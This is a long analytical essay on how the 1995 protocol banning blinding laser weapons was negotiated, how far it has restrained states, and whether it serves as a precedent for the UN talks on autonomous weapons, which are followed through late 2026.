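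Governments disagreed most over Article 2. The January draft forbade soldiers to blind people with any laser as a method of warfare, so that an army could not use its rangefinders to blind the enemy. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might face war crimes charges. Britain added that it would have to restrict its ordinary use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry more about the victims of blinding than about possible war criminals. The British and American fear seems overstated, since the draft exempted incidental blinding and courts often have to establish intent.

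The Americans also called "method of warfare" ambiguous. Peters answers that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions has a whole section on methods and means of warfare. According to Doswald-Beck, the phrase had caused the United States difficulties over the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Americans did not want to use it again in any context.

On 29 September Germany suggested a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people permanently with lasers, modelled on the existing rule against ordering that there be no survivors. China found this too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded an enemy without orders. Other delegates pointed out that soldiers give orders too, so the change would not remove their personal liability. Hoffmann then proposed banning the use of any laser "as a laser weapon" and adding a duty to train troops, an idea taken from Perry's September statement.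 Some delegates were still not satisfied, and on 3 October a working group led by a Bulgarian delegate produced a text under which states would instruct their forces to use lasers "in accordance with their normal function".

Sweden thought this too vague and asked a few delegations to meet again that evening. They agreed that states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness, including training and other practical measures. The Dutch apparently suggested the phrase about precautions, but Doswald-Beck could not say how the group arrived at the rest of the wording. The states concerned presented the text as the only possible compromise, and on 5 October nobody contested it.

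The duty in Article 2 therefore falls on governments. Doswald-Beck argues that it rules out any order to blind people with a laser. This is persuasive, because a commander who gives such an order is not taking precautions against blindness. China had raised a harder case, in which a soldier deliberately blinds someone with a rangefinder, without orders and despite proper training. The state may then have done all that Article 2 requires.

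The same evening meeting widened Article 3's exemption for incidental blinding by adding the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment", apparently to win some delegations' consent to Article 2. Campaigners saw a large loophole, because binoculars are optical equipment. Doswald-Beck answers that a laser does nothing to binoculars and blinds the person holding them, so nobody could call the injury incidental. This is a natural reading of "incidental", but Articles 1 and 2 protect only unenhanced vision, so a laser designed solely to blind people through binoculars may fall outside the ban even without the exemption.

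### How blind is blind?

Some delegations wanted a number in the definition of blindness, so that anyone could establish whether a state had broken the rule. One said its weapons designers needed a number too. Austria proposed 20/200, meaning that a person can see at 20 feet only what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The United States proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury before the ban applied.

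The ICRC brought John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, to Vienna to explain that neither figure suited the weapon. Such scales measure how blurred a person's sight is, which works for cataracts, but a laser destroys parts of the retina. Marshall recommended describing what the victim can no longer do. The delegates used both methods. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of vision that is "seriously disabling", which it equates to sight worse than 20/200 "measured using both eyes". A soldier who loses one eye but still sees well with the other apparently does not count as blind.

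Other gaps arose because time ran short. Austria had proposed that parties consult each other about alleged breaches, and India strongly supported this, but the committee never properly considered it. Delegates also agreed that the protocol should apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. They planned to copy the wording from the revised protocol on mines, but the talks on mines broke down. With no text to copy, they put the agreement in the committee's report instead of the treaty. In 2001 the parties amended the whole convention to cover civil wars, but only for states that accept the amendment.

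At the end, fifteen states said they would have preferred a stricter text. France said it would have liked an explicit ban on deliberate blinding. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that they understood the protocol to forbid all deliberate blinding, and the American delegation objected to statements of this kind. The parties adopted the text while disagreeing about whether it banned a practice or only a type of weapon.

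### Adoption and membership

The delegates finished negotiating on 5 October 1995. Their committee approved the text by consensus at a formal meeting on 6 October, which Arkin gives as the date of adoption. The full conference adopted it on 13 October, the date given in the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, at the end of its session in Vienna.

Doswald-Beck called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. But the 1899 declaration on gas projectiles also preceded the weapon's use, and some forces may have used lasers against eyes before the protocol. Britain fitted warships with a "Laser Dazzle Sight" in the early 1980s, and McCall cites reports that it contributed to the loss of three Argentine aircraft in the Falklands War. A defence ministry spokesman saw no evidence that the navy had used it there, but a British minister later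 admitted that it had. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. It is safer to say that states banned the weapon before any army had widely deployed lasers designed to blind permanently.

Hungary became the twentieth state to accept the protocol on 30 January 1998, according to the ICRC's *Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons to Become Binding International Law* (1998), and the ban took effect on 30 July. By then campaigners were worried about newer "dazzling" lasers, which Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) described as possible blinding weapons in disguise. The protocol has 109 parties, about six in seven members of the CCW.

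## Why did the blinding laser ban succeed, and how much did it restrain?

Governments ignored or rejected proposals to ban blinding lasers in the 1970s and 1980s, and the United States still opposed a ban in January 1995. Nine months later, the CCW's members adopted one by consensus. The earlier failures help identify why the ban succeeded, because a condition already present when a proposal failed cannot by itself explain why the last one passed.

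### What changed between 1986 and 1995

| Condition | 1986–87 | January 1995 | October 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary military lasers stay lawful | Sweden offered this | In the draft | In the protocol, in wider terms |
| Inspections | Not proposed | Undecided, with a production ban in brackets | None |
| Blinding lasers close to sale | Most governments thought them science fiction | Known mainly to specialists | Yes, in China and the United States |
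| Campaign comparing lasers with gas | None | Under way | Under way |
| American position | Opposed | Opposed | In favour, with conditions |
| Result | No ban | Draft only | Protocol |

Sweden offered from the start to exempt useful lasers. Doswald-Beck quotes its 1987 statement to a UN committee that lasers aimed at equipment would stay lawful even if they also injured people. The exemption could not persuade indifferent governments, but the ban would not have happened without it. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a memorandum for CCW delegates, lists the conditions governments set in Vienna. Japan wanted to keep lasers for guidance and measurement. The European Union and the Czech Republic wanted to protect legitimate military uses in general, and the United States also insisted on lasers for "countering optical or electro-optical devices". Mines Action Canada's *Lessons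 from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) likewise credits the decision to cover only anti-personnel weapons with bringing in many of the major powers.

States would probably not have reached consensus against a weapon that a major army badly wanted. Watts gives the simplest reason why no major army did. A laser hits only what is in its line of sight, so unlike a flamethrower, it could not reach enemies that other weapons couldn't. Wind and gravity barely affect the beam, but that is a modest advantage. Some officers disagreed. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that the US Marine Corps had a "validated requirement" for a laser weapon, and the army planned to buy about 2,500 of its rifle-mounted LCMS. The Pentagon's leaders overruled them. The low value of blinding lasers was therefore partly a judgement that officials made under pressure in 1995, after they had already spent a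 great deal on the weapon.

The protocol's wording also does not clearly protect people looking through optics, against whom blinding lasers are most useful. Doswald-Beck estimates that such lasers can permanently blind an unaided eye from several hundred metres away, and perhaps from a kilometre, while the danger to someone using optics extends to several kilometres. Rifles and machine guns are effective at the shorter range, so the laser's real advantage is at the longer range, against gunners and observers using optics.

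Because the protocol required consensus, it could not have been adopted unless the United States changed its position. In January 1995 the United States was the only state that objected to having a protocol at all, though Britain and France disliked the draft. Supporters could have negotiated a treaty elsewhere, as happened with mines two years later, but the United States, whose laser programmes were the best documented, would probably not have joined.

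Fear of proliferation helps explain why the United States changed its mind. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting thought that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, and the ICRC told the Vienna conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. An army that depends on highly trained pilots has more to lose from a cheap blinding weapon than a guerrilla force does. Doswald-Beck reports that when the Pentagon explained why it had cancelled the LCMS, it cited "an opportunity to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". This stated motive deserves more weight than the humanitarian speeches in Vienna because it came from the government whose consent mattered most.

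The Chinese weapon on sale and the American one nearing production made that fear credible and ended other governments' indifference. But the order to end the American programme came only five weeks after the army's contract for the weapon, the LCMS. If thousands of soldiers had already trained with it, the army would have had much more to defend.

The comparison with gas blindness came too late to explain the earliest support for a ban. Twelve of the thirteen governments that spoke in August 1994 approved of one, a month before the ICRC published its brochure showing gassed soldiers. The picture probably helped persuade parliaments and medical associations, which had no photographs of laser victims.

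Leaving out inspections mattered more. Under consensus, any one of the four states that objected to a production ban could have blocked the protocol. The ban on blinding lasers seems to have needed four things: a weapon that its likely buyers could give up, wording that did not ban other lasers, no inspections and American consent. Proliferation and clear signs that the weapon was coming helped bring about that consent, while the gas campaign was useful but not necessary. This account can't be tested, and other pressures might also have persuaded the United States.

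### Is it a precedent for autonomous weapons?

In a 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked CCW members to negotiate a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The two groups drew five parallels between these weapons and blinding lasers.

One parallel rests on the Martens Clause and its appeal to humanity and public conscience. The memorandum's main example is a European Parliament resolution that used the clause's language to condemn deliberate blinding. Human Rights Watch dates the resolution to June 1995, before the Vienna conference, but the text urged governments to ratify the protocol, which did not exist until October. Doswald-Beck dates it to 16 November. The resolution therefore cannot have helped produce the ban. The strongest such language the memorandum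 quotes from Vienna came from UN agencies and campaign groups. Public conscience may also have moved governments, but the evidence for that is thinner than Human Rights Watch suggests.

The memorandum also argues that danger to civilians drove the campaigns against both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. It quotes Austria, Denmark and Mexico on protecting civilians, but the conference was mainly about landmines, and a footnote concedes that Mexico was speaking of both landmines and lasers. Doswald-Beck remembered that the case against lasers was harder to make because they were not indiscriminate and officials cared less about injuries to soldiers. This weakens the parallel between the two campaigns, though it may strengthen the case against autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch considers far more dangerous to civilians.

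The parallel on proliferation is better supported for lasers than for autonomous weapons. For autonomous weapons, the memorandum cites a July 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned that the weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". But while fear of proliferation may make a government prefer that nobody has a weapon that adds little, the same fear is a reason to build a weapon first if it could decide a war. Human Rights Watch itself predicts an arms race in autonomous weapons because most states would want to keep up with their enemies.

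In 1995, India and Sweden thought existing law already forbade deliberate blinding, while Argentina thought no treaty covered laser weapons. All three could support a protocol that clarified the law. Governments disagree in much the same way about whether existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. A new treaty can end that uncertainty only if governments agree on what it should forbid, and they reached that agreement on lasers after the United States had changed its policy.

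Finally, the blinding laser ban did not stop useful laser technology from advancing. Armies went on developing laser guidance after 1995, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight. Human Rights Watch proposes a similarly narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Remote-controlled drones and self-driving cars would stay lawful, and the ban would cover research only if the technology had no other use or its makers explicitly intended it for autonomous weapons.

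Crootof, a law professor, replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). Crootof combined a historical study of successful bans with Watts's research to identify twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The table gives Crootof's view of those weapons, and its column on lasers combines Crootof's remarks with the events of 1995.

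| Trait that favours a ban | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon is ineffective | Partly | No, uniquely effective in some situations |
| Other means achieve the same end | Yes | Not always |
| Weapon is familiar | New, but its effects were understood | No |
| Law already covers similar weapons | No | No |
| Little social or military disruption | Yes | No |
| Armies have not adopted it | Yes, barely | No |
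| Causes superfluous injury | Most states thought so | Not necessarily |
| Inherently indiscriminate | No | Not necessarily |
| Notorious enough to rouse the public | Yes | Yes |
| States committed to a rule | By October | Mostly not |
| Clear and narrow ban | Yes | No |
| Violations can be identified | Sometimes | Extremely hard |

Blinding lasers lacked several of these traits, so a ban can succeed without all twelve. The two cases differ most in military value and in the clarity of the ban. Governments knew in 1995 what they were giving up, and Crootof adds that dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, could often do the same job. Crootof's example is American forces in Iraq, who used dazzlers years after the protocol, but dazzling lasers already existed in 1995, so delegates could have foreseen the substitute.

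Crootof also argues persuasively that violations of the laser ban are easier to detect than violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would be. Doctors can examine people blinded by a laser, but a person under attack usually cannot tell whether a human or a program chose the target. This advantage is easy to exaggerate, though, because an eye injury does not reveal whether the beam came from a purpose-built weapon or a rangefinder, and the protocol bans only weapons designed to blind.

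Human Rights Watch and Crootof disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Human Rights Watch argued that a revolutionary weapon makes a ban more urgent, while Crootof argued that it makes governments less willing to accept one, and both can be right. They also disagreed about whether fully autonomous weapons already existed. Human Rights Watch defined them narrowly and thought they were years away. Crootof argued that armies were already using weapons that select and engage targets independently, and that nobody had agreed where the "fully" autonomous kind began. On Crootof's definition, a ban could no longer be pre-emptive. Yet both wanted new rules and a CCW expert group to discuss them, and Crootof preferred a new framework convention with protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

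### Earlier bans on untried weapons

When the protocol took effect, the ICRC officially adopted Doswald-Beck's claim that no weapon had been banned in advance since 1868. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* reprints the announcement, and Mines Action Canada's list of advance bans likewise contains only the 1868 ban and the laser protocol. The list should include the 1899 gas declaration, which Crootof also cites, and a ban from the same year on dropping explosives from balloons. Watts adds biological weapons, which few states were thought to possess in quantity when the 1925 Geneva Protocol covered them.

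Blinding lasers may not belong on the list. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) cites an ICRC account of an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and immediately went blind. A 1997 CIA document reported more than 4,000 eye injuries from Iraqi lasers among Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, and the agency inferred that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to cause casualties. If the CIA was right, Iraq had used lasers against eyes on a large scale before the ban, though perhaps ordinary lasers rather than ones designed to blind.

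Engineers first designed explosive bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 there was a version that also exploded in softer targets, including people. Russia offered to give the bullets up if others did, and nineteen states signed a declaration renouncing them in 1868. At Britain's insistence, the declaration applied only to wars among its parties, which left British troops free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

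In the 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded in the body. The British government argued that the 1868 declaration did not cover the bullet because it did not explode. Critics said it broke the spirit of the declaration, and in 1899 the Hague conference banned expanding bullets too, partly because other powers were glad to take a weapon away from Britain. Britain had accepted the ban by 1907.

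The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons failed. Delegates objected to such bombing because nobody could aim properly, and they limited the ban to five years because they expected better aircraft soon. Britain refused to join. By 1907 it feared that air power would threaten its navy and supported renewal, but the countries ahead in aviation were now opposed. Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the first declaration, did not ratify the 1907 renewal. An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and within a few years the main belligerents of the First World War were bombing cities.

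Some scholars of weapons law nonetheless see value in rules that fail in this way. They argue that an early rule brings a weapon under the law, gives later negotiators wording and analogies to use, and forces governments to justify ignoring it. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France defended the raid by saying that the factories made poison gas. The 1907 conference could not save the balloon ban, but it extended the rule against attacking undefended towns to attack "by whatever means". Lawyers drafted detailed rules on air warfare in 1923. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities. In 1977 states finally agreed on treaty rules limiting air attacks.

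The history of bullets supports this claim well, because the second ban followed within about thirty years and its backers openly relied on the first. The history of bombing supports it less well, because the 1977 treaty came seventy-eight years after the balloon declaration, with the Second World War in between. The later bombing rules also draw on the much older idea that armies should spare civilians, so states might have written them without any ban on balloons. A narrow early ban can also do harm, as when Britain used the exact words of the 1868 text to defend the dum-dum.

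Later law has already built on the laser protocol. When Belgium drafted the war crime adopted in 2017, it took its description of the weapon from the protocol.

### What the protocol leaves lawful

The protocol does not stop a government from designing, building or storing blinding lasers. The 1995 conference recognised "the need for achieving the total prohibition" of the weapons, but the parties have never agreed to ban these acts. The protocol also applies only in armed conflict. Austria had proposed that it apply in peacetime too, and seven states wanted it to cover all circumstances.

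Police forces can therefore buy dazzlers, and armies can too if the devices are not designed to blind permanently. Drollette (2014) describes one military model, the Glare Enforcer, that is supposed to measure the distance to a person and reduce its power at close range, where dazzlers are dangerous. Another model, intended for the police, is supposed to cause nausea by flashing rapidly. Drollette asks whether such devices could do lasting harm by accident or after a small modification, and concludes that the world was moving closer to blinding weapons despite the protocol. By contrast, a 2006 article in The Army Lawyer, the US Army's legal journal, was titled "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons".

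The ban covers only lasers designed to blind, so armies may still burn an enemy to death with a laser, under the same general rules as for any other weapon. In late 2014 the US Navy announced that a $40 million laser aboard the USS Ponce was ready to fire at aircraft and small boats, at 59 cents a shot. An admiral said that the navy would not aim it at people, but Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* points out that the law did not require this restraint. Crootof calls the distinction between killing and blinding "morally bizarre" but explains it by the interests of the states that drew it.

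Just Security goes further and blames the ICRC for treating blindness as worse than death. The ICRC had written that blindness leaves a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently", and Just Security calls this an insult to the many blind people who do both. It also argues that medicine may soon be able to reverse the injury, which would remove the reason for the ban, so armies might have to kill people they could have blinded. The criticism of the ICRC's language is fair. The rest is weaker, because armies can still use dazzlers to stop people without killing them. An army that gives up blinding lasers also doesn't have to kill everyone it would have blinded, since most people hit by ordinary weapons survive.

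### Reported incidents since 1995

Lasers have injured several people's eyes in military settings since the protocol, but nobody has proved that a state used a laser built to blind. The Wikipedia article *ZM-87* describes how an American naval officer in a Canadian helicopter suffered a retinal injury in April 1997 while passing a Russian freighter, the *Kapitan Man*. In October 1998, somebody aimed a laser at an American helicopter over Bosnia and injured the pilot and a crewman.

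The case closest to a breach of the ban's purpose happened in 2003, when laser detectors on two American Apache helicopters went off near the Korean demilitarised zone. A spokesman for US forces said that neither pilot was injured and that such detections happened occasionally (UPI, 2003). Intelligence officials told a newspaper that North Korea had probably acquired ZM-87s, the Chinese weapon shown at arms fairs in 1995. The crews had no eye protection at the time, and Stars and Stripes' *U.S. says Apache copters were targeted by laser weapons near Korean DMZ* relays a report that the army then made it compulsory on those patrols. North Korea is not a party to the protocol. If China supplied the weapons after joining it, the transfer would have been illegal, but these accounts don't show when or how North Korea got them.

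Ukraine's border service counted seven cases between 2014 and October 2018 in which Russian-led forces had used blinding lasers against its troops. At least five of the victims recovered almost completely. The last victim was watching the other side through binoculars when he saw a yellow flash, and he lost about 80 per cent of the function of his right eye. It would be hard to show that the protocol covers even this injury, because he was using optics, the damage was to one eye while the definition of blindness measures vision using both, and nobody had identified the device.

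These cases weaken confidence in Crootof's 2015 statement that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. They don't refute it, because a soldier can also injure an eye with a laser rangefinder. The numbers are also small, given that armies have been putting lasers on vehicles, aircraft and rifles for three decades.

The lasers that armed forces now field are far more powerful than the ones delegates discussed in Vienna, and their targets are mostly drones. According to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026), the American military shot down three drones belonging to a drug cartel over southern Texas in a single week in August. Six months earlier, it had mistakenly destroyed a drone that belonged to the US border agency, which led the aviation authority to close more airspace near El Paso, according to *US military uses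 laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). The ban does not cover these lasers because their purpose is to burn through a drone's structure. A beam of that strength can still damage eyes well beyond its target. The protocol requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people in war, but this duty does not apply to peacetime operations like those along the Texas border.

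### Did the ban or a lack of demand keep blinding lasers away?

Campaigners give the ban much of the credit for restraint. Mines Action Canada says that it halted the American and Chinese programmes, and Human Rights Watch suggests that the stigma may have restrained even states outside the protocol. The timing partly supports them. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS in the last days of the negotiations, and Doswald-Beck saw signs by 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn its ZM-87 from the market. Known production of the weapon had ended by December 2000, according to Wikipedia.

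But the treaty cannot have required the American cancellation, because it took effect in 1998 and the United States joined only in 2009. Demand was also uncertain before negotiations began. Human Rights Watch believed in 1995 that, despite at least twenty years of work on tactical lasers, no country had begun full-scale production or fielded the weapons in significant numbers. The United States sent two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but did not use them. In 2015 the states outside the protocol included Egypt, Iran, Syria and both Koreas. Apart from the suspicions about North Korea, none of them is known to have equipped its army with blinding lasers, although no treaty forbade it. Either stigma or a lack of interest could explain this.

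Technology has probably further reduced demand for blinding lasers. Soldiers increasingly view the battlefield through cameras and screens, which keep the beam out of their eyes, and a drone's operator may be many kilometres away.

The negotiations probably ended a weapon whose support was already weak. The American army wanted the LCMS enough to sign a contract, and without the Vienna conference the first 50 weapons would probably have reached soldiers. The conference gave officials an easy choice between a marginal weapon and their negotiating position. Since then the protocol has made it embarrassing to start again. Nobody can say how strong that restraint is, because no government is known to have wanted the weapon badly since 1995. Armies that wanted to attack people who were looking through binoculars or gunsights could also argue that the protocol allowed it. Doswald-Beck expected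 them to refrain from this too, since the United States had given up the LCMS even though its official targets were optical devices. Without inspections, outsiders can check whether armies have refrained only by looking for injured soldiers.

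## Why have talks on autonomous weapons not produced a ban?

The CCW's parties negotiated the laser protocol in nine months, but they have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 and still have not agreed to start negotiating a treaty. In November 2026 their Seventh Review Conference gave a group of experts two more years to write a text and left open whether it would be legally binding.

### Thirteen years of talks

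In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons, and experts met in Geneva the following May. The meetings became annual, and at the end of 2016 the parties replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 they adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles from the group's work, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for the decision to use them. Many governments wanted to move on to a treaty at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but the conference only extended the discussions.

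The group's next mandate, in 2023, was to assemble the "elements" of an instrument by 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so even governments that did not want a treaty could accept the task.

Supporters of a treaty also took the question to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four, and in May 2025 it held consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW. That September, 42 states told the experts in Geneva that their draft was good enough to negotiate from. The United States voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution but against the 2025 one.

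The expert group held its last session under the old mandate in early September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that most countries supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. The United States also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its view of the text. The group adopted a report on 4 September. Later that month the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the negotiations, that the American and Russian delegations had removed several safeguards (relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026).

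### Two tiers

Most treaty proposals take a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. A total ban would cover ships' missile defences, which no navy would give up. With two tiers, negotiators can restrict such systems and keep the prohibition narrow.

Governments disagree about which autonomous weapons to prohibit. The Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose behaviour the user cannot predict and weapons that target people. In 2022, seven European states, including France and Germany, instead proposed prohibiting systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Armies would give up little under the European proposal, because few commanders would want a weapon that no commander controls. They would give up more under the Red Cross proposal, which would prohibit a drone that searches a trench for soldiers, however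 reliably it works.

The experts' text of September 2026 describes second-tier measures but does not settle the matter. It says states should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, set appropriate limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. It also says they should guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. But the text presents these measures as ways of obeying existing law, and the word "appropriate" lets each government set its own limits.

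The text puts no specific weapon in the first tier. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross told the review conference that the experts had not agreed on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed the general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support in the group but did not make it into the final text.

### Which weapons count as autonomous?

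The experts did agree on a working description. An autonomous weapon system combines weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. The description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time of the strike. It applies to real types of equipment as follows.

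| System | Who chooses the target | Autonomous under the experts' text? |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | No |
| Cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates | The planners, before launch | No |
| Drone that steers itself onto a target its pilot has marked | The pilot | Probably not |
| Loitering munition that hunts for any radar in an area | The weapon | Yes |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles | The weapon | Probably, since it could also hit a crewed aircraft |
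| Software that recommends targets to an officer | The officer, on the software's advice | No |

Defining autonomous weapons only by their ability to operate independently puts missile defences that have been in use for decades in the same category as drones that hunt soldiers. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without an order for each shot. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about 15 seconds, so waiting for a person to approve each burst could mean losing the ship. Few people object to a machine that shoots at missiles over open sea.

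Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. Israel's Harpy, designed to destroy air defences, looks for radar signals and attacks the source without human approval. Its successor, the Harop, can send video to an operator who picks the target. The two look and fly much alike, but under the experts' text the Harpy is autonomous and a Harop used in this way is not. The Harpy also selects targets simply, by recognising a type of radio signal that civilians rarely emit. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* points out that not every autonomous weapon relies on AI. Even a landmine comes close to meeting the usual definitions, since it attacks whoever sets it off.

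Target-recommendation software raises the opposite problem, because it can influence thousands of strikes while a person formally decides on each one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes AI-assisted systems that Israel and the United States used in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. It also relays press reports that the US military wants to reach 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, one officer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and a hundred officers would have six minutes for each. The experts' text treats both arrangements alike, since a human chooses the target in both. A treaty would ban a weapon that chooses its own targets but not software whose list an officer approves in seconds, though a campaigner may see little difference between them.

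Some governments have defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition covers no weapon in service. In a 2018 position paper, China described them as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn beyond their makers' expectations. That year China also told the expert group that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and no weapon then met that standard. A government can support a ban on such weapons without changing its plans. The description that the expert group agreed on in September 2026 is wider, so a ban based on it would restrict governments more. This may partly explain why the group could agree on it only in a text that bans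 nothing.

### The case that existing law is enough

The American argument against a treaty begins with existing humanitarian law, which nobody in the talks disputes already applies to autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a machine to attack civilians commits a war crime with or without a new protocol. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States added that no one had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Supporters of the technology also expect it to react faster than people and make fewer mistakes.

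Washington therefore proposed a nonbinding text, which states could apply without waiting for parliaments to ratify it and could revise as the technology changed. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software took a long time to fix, which gives this argument some support. Le Poidevin reports that Russia, India and Turkey shared the view that existing law provides the framework.

The weakness of the argument is that existing law sets duties without specifying how much of the judging a person must do. For example, an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off an attack if the balance changes. The drafters assumed that a person would do this weighing near the time of the strike, because only a person could. A commander who releases a drone to search a district for six hours has made some judgement in advance, and lawyers can disagree about whether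 it is enough. Each government decides this for its own weapons, as it does for every general rule.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. The experts' text states that it cannot pass to the machine, but it could still fall on the commander who authorised the mission, the soldier who configured the weapon or the company that wrote the software. The Red Cross argues that users who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot be sure of using it lawfully. The American position only partly addresses this concern, by relying on general rules that already forbid indiscriminate weapons. If the United States accepts that these rules forbid weapons with unforeseeable effects, it should give up little by writing that into a protocol. Its refusal suggests that it also wants to avoid later disputes about which of its own systems would be prohibited.

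### Where the states stand

Governments that wanted a treaty did not all want the same one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year. In a paper of 13 November, they argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding text as a matter of urgency. Peru has wanted a ban for years, and Human Rights Watch listed it in 2020 among thirty states that had called for one. The Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year.

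Russia opposed any negotiations. The United States was willing to discuss the subject for another five years, but only if the result was voluntary. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

France and Germany took positions in between. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and nonbinding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" and avoided the word "protocol". The Guardian counted both among countries that wanted a nonbinding agreement, which seems too strong a description of France's position if Politico's account is right. Both had moved away from the clear prohibition they had proposed in 2022.

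China's position is harder to determine. It abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in October 2026, yet in November the Guardian listed it, with Iran and Ukraine, among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. China risks little by expressing willingness when Russia and the United States are sure to object, and its narrow definition of autonomous weapons would limit what it had to give up. American delegates in Geneva reported that President Xi Jinping and President Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. India has been more consistent, voting against the first Assembly resolution in 2023 and siding with the American view in September 2026.

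### What war has changed

*Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) assessed these weapons against criteria that Watts had developed from earlier bans. Watts concluded that some features made the weapons easier to regulate, but that the obstacles outweighed them. The main obstacle was uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. Governments were unlikely to accept a specific treaty or a pre-emptive ban in the near future, because they do not like to give something up before they know its value.

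The forecast has held for ten years, though the main reason has changed. Armies now have battlefield evidence that autonomy is useful. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack alone does not need the link. Autonomy also lets one soldier launch many drones that would once each have needed a pilot. A government that doubted the value of these weapons in 2016 can now see a particular use for them and see its enemies developing them. The Pentagon was in the opposite position when it gave up its blinding laser in 1995.

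The Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, weeks before the review conference. Once a command has a budget and officers, part of the armed forces has an interest in keeping the weapons legal, so a ban becomes harder to achieve with each year of talks. Brazil's delegate told the conference that these weapons were already in use and that states were late in regulating them.

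It is uncertain how late a ban would be. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but not yet on a wide scale. A ban might therefore still come before widespread use, as the laser ban did. War also does not lead every government to oppose new rules. Ukraine has as much reason as any state to want autonomous drones, yet the Guardian counted it among those open to a protocol.

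### How a dispute over observers blocked the agenda

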